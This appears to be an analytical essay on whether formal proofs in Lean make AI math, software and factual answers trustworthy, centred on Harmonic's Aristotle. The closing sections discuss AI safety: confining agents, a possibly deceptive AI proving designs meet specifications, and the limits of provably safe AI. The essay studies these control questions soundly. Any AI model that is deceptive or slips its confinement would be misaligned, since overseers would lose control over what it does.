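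The theorem covers every possible case, so it doesn't show how often an AI will mistranslate the questions people actually ask. Human translators have no known way around it either. The result doesn't apply to an AI that may reply "I can't tell whether this number exists", or to one that explicitly assumes in the formal statement that N exists. The theorem also uses "ambiguity" in a narrow sense. The confusion over Problem #124 was much more ordinary, since Erdős had asked two different questions, and an expert could sort it out in a morning. The polynomial and the Navier–Stokes lemmas are more worrying for Tenev's claim than the theorem is.

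In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Lean users quickly objected, as Bastounis and colleagues recount. By Meta's figures, 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been formalised. Jack McCarthy, who went through it, put the accurate share at 0%. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. One critic's verdict on one book doesn't establish a general error rate, and Aristotle may well do better, but it does suggest that a second AI is a poor substitute for a person who knows the subject.

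### OpenAI's results on 372 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the problems, or about 156, came with a complete Lean certificate, a formal proof that anyone can recheck. The other 216 or so lacked a complete certificate.

Within 24 hours of posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at the frontier.

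Leech and colleagues do not say whether any of the three withdrawn proofs had a certificate. If none had, the withdrawals support Tenev, because the errors would be of the sort that a Lean check catches. A withdrawn proof with a certificate would be much harder to reconcile with his claim. It would mean that either the formal statement was unfaithful or the manuscript no longer matched its Lean version. OpenAI evidently expected errors mainly where it had no Lean proof. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports the company's warning that some of the unformalised results might contain mistakes.

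Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, no one had confirmed that the formal statements of the certified results matched the original problems. Later that month Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured the proofs. Aryal found that intermediate claims made 40% of these proofs larger than they would otherwise have been, compared with 13% of proofs in Mathlib. These measurements describe how the proofs are built, so they don't show whether the formal statements match the original problems.

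### Reading the statement and not the proof

The best reply to these concerns is that formal statements are short. The most striking result in OpenAI's release shows that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Other people have also rerun the Lean check. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Bastounis and colleagues, while the statement of the theorem fits on one line.

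A short statement helps less when it needs new definitions, because a wrong definition can make a hard theorem trivial. Definitions in Mathlib are safer, since many people have used them and would probably have noticed any mistakes.

Mathematicians can also review statements once and reuse them. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a public library of formal statements that relies on careful human review. Its maintainers also plan to run AlphaProof on the library from time to time to look for mistranslations, since a two-line proof of a famous conjecture usually means that someone wrote the conjecture down wrongly. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, people review each new problem by hand, and a program called Comparator then verifies submitted solutions. Such a tool can stop an AI from quietly proving something other than the reviewed statement, but it can't detect whether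 the reviewers misunderstood the problem.

Tenev himself says his claim depends on how the statement is set up, and he calls Aristotle's autoformalisation the best he knows of. This compares it with competitors, but a user would need to know how often the translation is wrong.

Someone who can read Lean also has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. For Problem #124, Bloom, Buzzard, Tao and others on a public forum established within about a day what Aristotle had and hadn't proved. But the number of statements to check is growing. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 318 Erdős problems with a solution recorded in Lean by 17 October 2026, and most of the questions that Harmonic hopes to answer will not be famous. A customer who asks in English because he can't read Lean can't check even a nine-line statement, so he has to trust the AI's translation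 much as he would trust a chatbot's answer.

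## Extending the claim to software, facts and AI safety

Lean began as a tool for checking software, and Tenev wants to use it for that again, since nobody will read a million lines of AI-written code either. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he asked why AI would go on writing Python and Java, which exist for human readers. He predicted that software will increasingly use languages that allow formal verification, starting with mission-critical programs, where specialists already write proofs by hand. Eventually he expects "formal vibe coding". Achim spoke of a "bug-free software future". A 2026 Harmonic product page, titled *The AI agent that proves software correct*, presents software verification as a current capability.

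The idea has support outside the company. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that he would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handcrafted code "with all its artisanal bugs". Like Tenev, he isn't worried about hallucinations that the checker filters out. If they are right, engineers will spend less time on code and more on specifications, the precise descriptions of what programs must do.

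### A sorting function that returns nothing

Testing runs a program on selected inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows without running the program. In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, says that testing finds plenty of problems, but you never quite know whether one more remains.

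But the proof only covers what the specification mentions. Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

```lean
def badSort (_ : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (badSort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

This function ignores its input and returns the empty list. Lean accepts the theorem because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The function is therefore "proved correct" even though it discards all three numbers when given 3, 1, 2.

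A better specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the condition on repeats, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. Even the better version would allow a program that takes a year to sort ten numbers. A programmer would notice at once that requiring only sorted output lets a program return an empty list, but few real specifications are this short, and gaps in longer ones are harder to notice.

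### Aristotle's result on VERINA

In December 2025, Harmonic tested Aristotle on VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta. In the form Harmonic used, each task supplies a program and the conditions its input and output must meet. Aristotle had to prove that the output meets its conditions whenever the input does, or find a counterexample. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 and refuted 23, resolving 183 of the 189 tasks (96.8%).

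Aristotle did not write these programs or decide what they should do. *VERINA* also includes tests of writing code and specifications, but *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) says Harmonic's result covers only "the verification part". The score is therefore good evidence that Aristotle can prove things about small programs, but no evidence that it can work out what a customer wants.

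One of the 23 refutations concerned a program that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Here 4 and 1 tie, with two appearances each. The specification required tied numbers to come out in order of first appearance, and the program didn't follow that rule. Harmonic's page first lists this as proof that the algorithm "has a bug", and further down says that the specification was wrong. Aristotle's proof is compatible with either, because it shows only that the program and the specification disagree. (It also uses `native_decide`, so it relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.)

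The researchers built VERINA by hand, yet almost one in eight of its programs failed to match their specifications. Aristotle did well to find these mismatches, but they also suggest that even experts find it hard to write correct specifications. When a specification is instead too weak, the proof succeeds without any warning.

Larger programs are harder. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports that Aristotle solved 69% of 100 tasks from real-world software verification, against 94% for the company's own prover. Logical Intelligence is a competitor, so its figures call for some caution. The LessWrong essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes how a correct formal model of a program can be written in a way that makes proofs about it very hard, a difficulty that may grow with AI-written code.

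### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The most impressive support for Tenev's forecast came from another company's AI, using a proof assistant other than Lean. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work in a few weeks with Theorem, a verification company.

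Anthropic started from fuzz tests, which bombard a program with odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and restated what each test checked for as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant, checked it. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, which is also more than anyone will read.

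EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states the exact guarantee, which covers 239 test entry points in the 123 libraries. For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The program must be single-threaded and compiled for RISC-V chips, with a fixed amount of memory, and the proof uses a mathematical model of Linux rather than Linux itself. Some proofs hold only for code that Claude patched first. The libraries may still have other bugs.

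An image decoder that turned every file into a blank picture could meet this specification, unless the original test happened to check the picture. This is the same problem as in the empty list example. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

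A narrow proof can still be useful. While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for that format. This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. It was possible because engineers wrote down decades ago what zlib should do, whereas most software has no such document.

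Errors can also occur in the software that verified code depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a Lean-verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. One remedy is to prove properties of the finished machine code, as Anthropic did, so that the compiler no longer has to be trusted. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Malte Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a far more common chip design than RISC-V.

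Companies that sell verified code have already had to address their own loose wording. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries of Cryspen, a firm known for formal verification. Cryspen's Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied that he had learned to resist simplifying the guarantees for a larger audience, and that the company was revising its documentation. The two firms are in open dispute, and neither is neutral. But Bhargavan's standard is sensible, and "proves software correct" doesn't meet it, because a claim should state which properties the proof covers, against which specification, and under which assumptions.

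### "All is love" and axioms from the news

A proof about the world establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. Their truth depends on the facts, which nobody can choose the way a programmer chooses what a sorting function should do.

Nathan Labenz, who hosted the February 2026 interview, had asked Aristotle to prove that "all is love". It refused, calling this a philosophical statement beyond what Lean could prove. Tenev said that the first version would have built a theory for the statement and returned "a correct proof that it's probably true". He did not describe the theory, but Lean makes it easy to invent one:

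```lean
axiom Thing : Type
axiom IsLove : Thing → Prop
axiom everything_is_love : ∀ x : Thing, IsLove x

theorem all_is_love (x : Thing) : IsLove x :=
  everything_is_love x
```

Lean accepts this, because the third axiom is the conclusion itself. A reader who checked the list of axioms would see the trick, but a definition can hide it better. If `IsLove` were defined as a property that everything has, the theorem would need no special axiom. In both cases, the proof is valid but provides no information about love.

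Harmonic was right to have Aristotle refuse, though Tenev explained this mainly as a way to steer users towards what the product does best. He expects its range to grow. He said it was not inconceivable that a future system would take current events from the internet, use them as axioms and "fact-check and make conclusions based on real world events", but added that this was not Harmonic's focus.

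Tenev's own example shows where verifying a factual answer could work. He wanted to know when he could next see a total solar eclipse from within 50 miles of Palo Alto, which chatbots tend to get wrong because they have to calculate the answer. The premises are the orbits of the Earth and Moon, which astronomers know extremely well, and the rest is geometry, so checking the reasoning removes most of the risk of a wrong answer.

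News reports are much worse premises. Suppose a conclusion needs ten of them, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, even if Lean verifies every step that follows. Conflicting reports are worse, because they can make every statement provable. If one newspaper reports 12 people injured in an accident and another reports 14, a system that adopts both figures as axioms can derive 12 = 14, and from that contradiction it can prove anything. The system could avoid this by recording only that each newspaper printed its figure, but its proofs would then cover only what was printed, and someone would still have to decide which newspaper to believe.

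A language model would presumably also have to extract the axioms from the articles, and could misread or invent them. Many of the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice, such as court cases that never happened, are false premises, so such a product wouldn't eliminate hallucination. It would still be useful, because Lean would help with conclusions that don't follow from the reported facts and would force the system to list its premises where a reader could inspect them, which most chatbots don't do reliably.

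Achim makes a narrower claim. He told Labenz that he and Tenev "disagree a little bit", and that Aristotle's range extends to anything "quantitative and logical in nature", where people can agree on what counts as a valid step. He also expects AI to produce perhaps five self-consistent theories by 2030 that unify quantum mechanics and general relativity. Physicists would then have to build colliders to find out which is right. At least four of the five would be wrong about the universe, even though every step in them was valid. This is hard to reconcile with a leaflet in which Harmonic calls truthful AI "a formal systems challenge rather than just a statistical one".

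### Safe because verified, or safe because confined

In its founding post, Harmonic predicted that models with verifiable reasoning would be "fundamentally safe" and said that AI needs such reasoning to be "truthful, explainable, and aligned with us". The post names aerospace, chip design and healthcare as early uses. In those industries, "safe" largely means that the equipment works as intended, and Harmonic's argument is reasonable there because an autopilot controller that has been proved correct should fail less often than one that hasn't.

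Alignment concerns what the AI is trying to do. A formal proof establishes a theorem but doesn't reveal the model's aims, since a model with any aims could prove the same theorem. Achim touched on alignment when Labenz asked about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He said people want interpretability to make sure that a system does the right thing and "aligns with the user's intent", and he offered Lean output as the solution. He left the question of how the model itself works for "down the road".

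Tenev was "not so worried" because Aristotle had limited access to the outside world, not because of its proofs. He expected the first incidents to resemble cybersecurity breaches, caused by models that run on their own and send requests to other systems. He said Harmonic would have to take the danger "much more seriously" once it connected the model to the outside world. Limited access is a sound reason for modest confidence, but only until that happens. Earlier in the interview he had looked forward to Aristotle running a spacecraft, like the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but a benevolent one that doesn't go crazy".

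The next month, Harmonic launched Aristotle Agent, which Tenev introduced on X as "the world's first autonomous mathematician". According to *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev touts autonomous mathematician as Harmonic unveils Aristotle Agent*, it can edit files and work for up to 24 hours without assistance, and some users merge its code into their projects unchanged. Harmonic says the agent can work directly inside a customer's code repository.

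Editing a repository is very different from sending emails, so the launch weakens Tenev's reason but doesn't refute it. Code in a repository eventually runs, though, and a person who merges it unread removes one of the barriers. Lean files could also already contain commands that run during compilation.

Other people's agents can also connect Aristotle to the outside world. In a project by Vasily Ilin, Anthropic's Claude Code ran an autonomous loop, managed the repository and wrote 99% of the Lean code, while Aristotle proved 111 difficult lemmas and caught 28 false conjectures. Aristotle's job was narrow, but it was part of a system with a broader one. How confined Aristotle is depends on each customer's set-up, which Harmonic doesn't control.

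### Correct results that do harm

Even a perfectly confined AI could return something dangerous, such as ransomware with a valid Lean proof that victims can't undo its encryption without paying for the key. The proof would make the program more dangerous, because criminals need ransomware to have this property.

Anthropic (2026) published a more serious example on 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, but both restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and brought forward the migration of their own systems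 to the first half of 2027.

These findings are dangerous because they are true, and nobody restricted them for fear that they were hallucinations. A machine-checked proof would, if anything, add to the danger, because an attacker could then be sure that the method works. The findings also give defenders time to replace the weak cryptography, which is why the companies defend looking for them. Whether such a result does more good than harm depends on who gets it and when, which Lean does not affect.

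### Proofs about the AI itself

Some researchers want to go much further than Harmonic and prove that an AI system's behaviour is safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only path to guaranteed control of very powerful AI. Their best argument is that checking a proof doesn't require trust in whoever wrote it. A powerful and possibly deceptive AI could therefore design a system and prove that it meets human requirements, and people would need to trust only the requirements and a small proof checker.

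In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues list three things such a guarantee needs: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the model would describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would forbid dangerously low levels. The verifier would check a proof that the controller never causes them, or that the probability of it doing so is below some tiny threshold.

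In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A proof about an insulin pump holds for the equations, but the patient may have skipped lunch, or the sensor may be faulty. He also argued that the threats people fear most from AI are too complex to model in the necessary detail. An insulin pump has only one output, whereas proving that an AI will never help anyone make a biological weapon would require a model of biology and human behaviour that nobody knows how to write.

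Defenders of the approach can reply that the guarantee was always relative to the model, and that the model needn't be complete if it is built on cautious assumptions, such as the worst plausible patient. Engineers build bridges this way. The reply works well for pumps and bridges, where people know what failure looks like, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose AI that talks to millions of people, because its specification would have to define harm.

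Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would rescue the approach in time. For software, the proofs for 123 libraries suggest that he was too pessimistic, and that Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect AI to make verification much less work. But those proofs are about chips and operating systems, which people designed and documented, so they don't answer his objection about the physical world. Even proofs about designed systems rest on many assumptions. The ones that the Ethereum Foundation reviewed, for a system that certifies computations, assume that Lean's kernel and a translation of the official RISC-V specification are correct and that the computer's memory is consistent, among other things.

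For now, proving properties of the software that confines an AI looks more promising than proving properties of the AI itself. Engineers could try to prove that the program that carries a model's output never opens a network connection. Such a proof would support Tenev's argument from confinement better than a description of what Aristotle happens to produce. But the program would still let Lean files through, and one of them could contain a method for breaking widely used cryptography.
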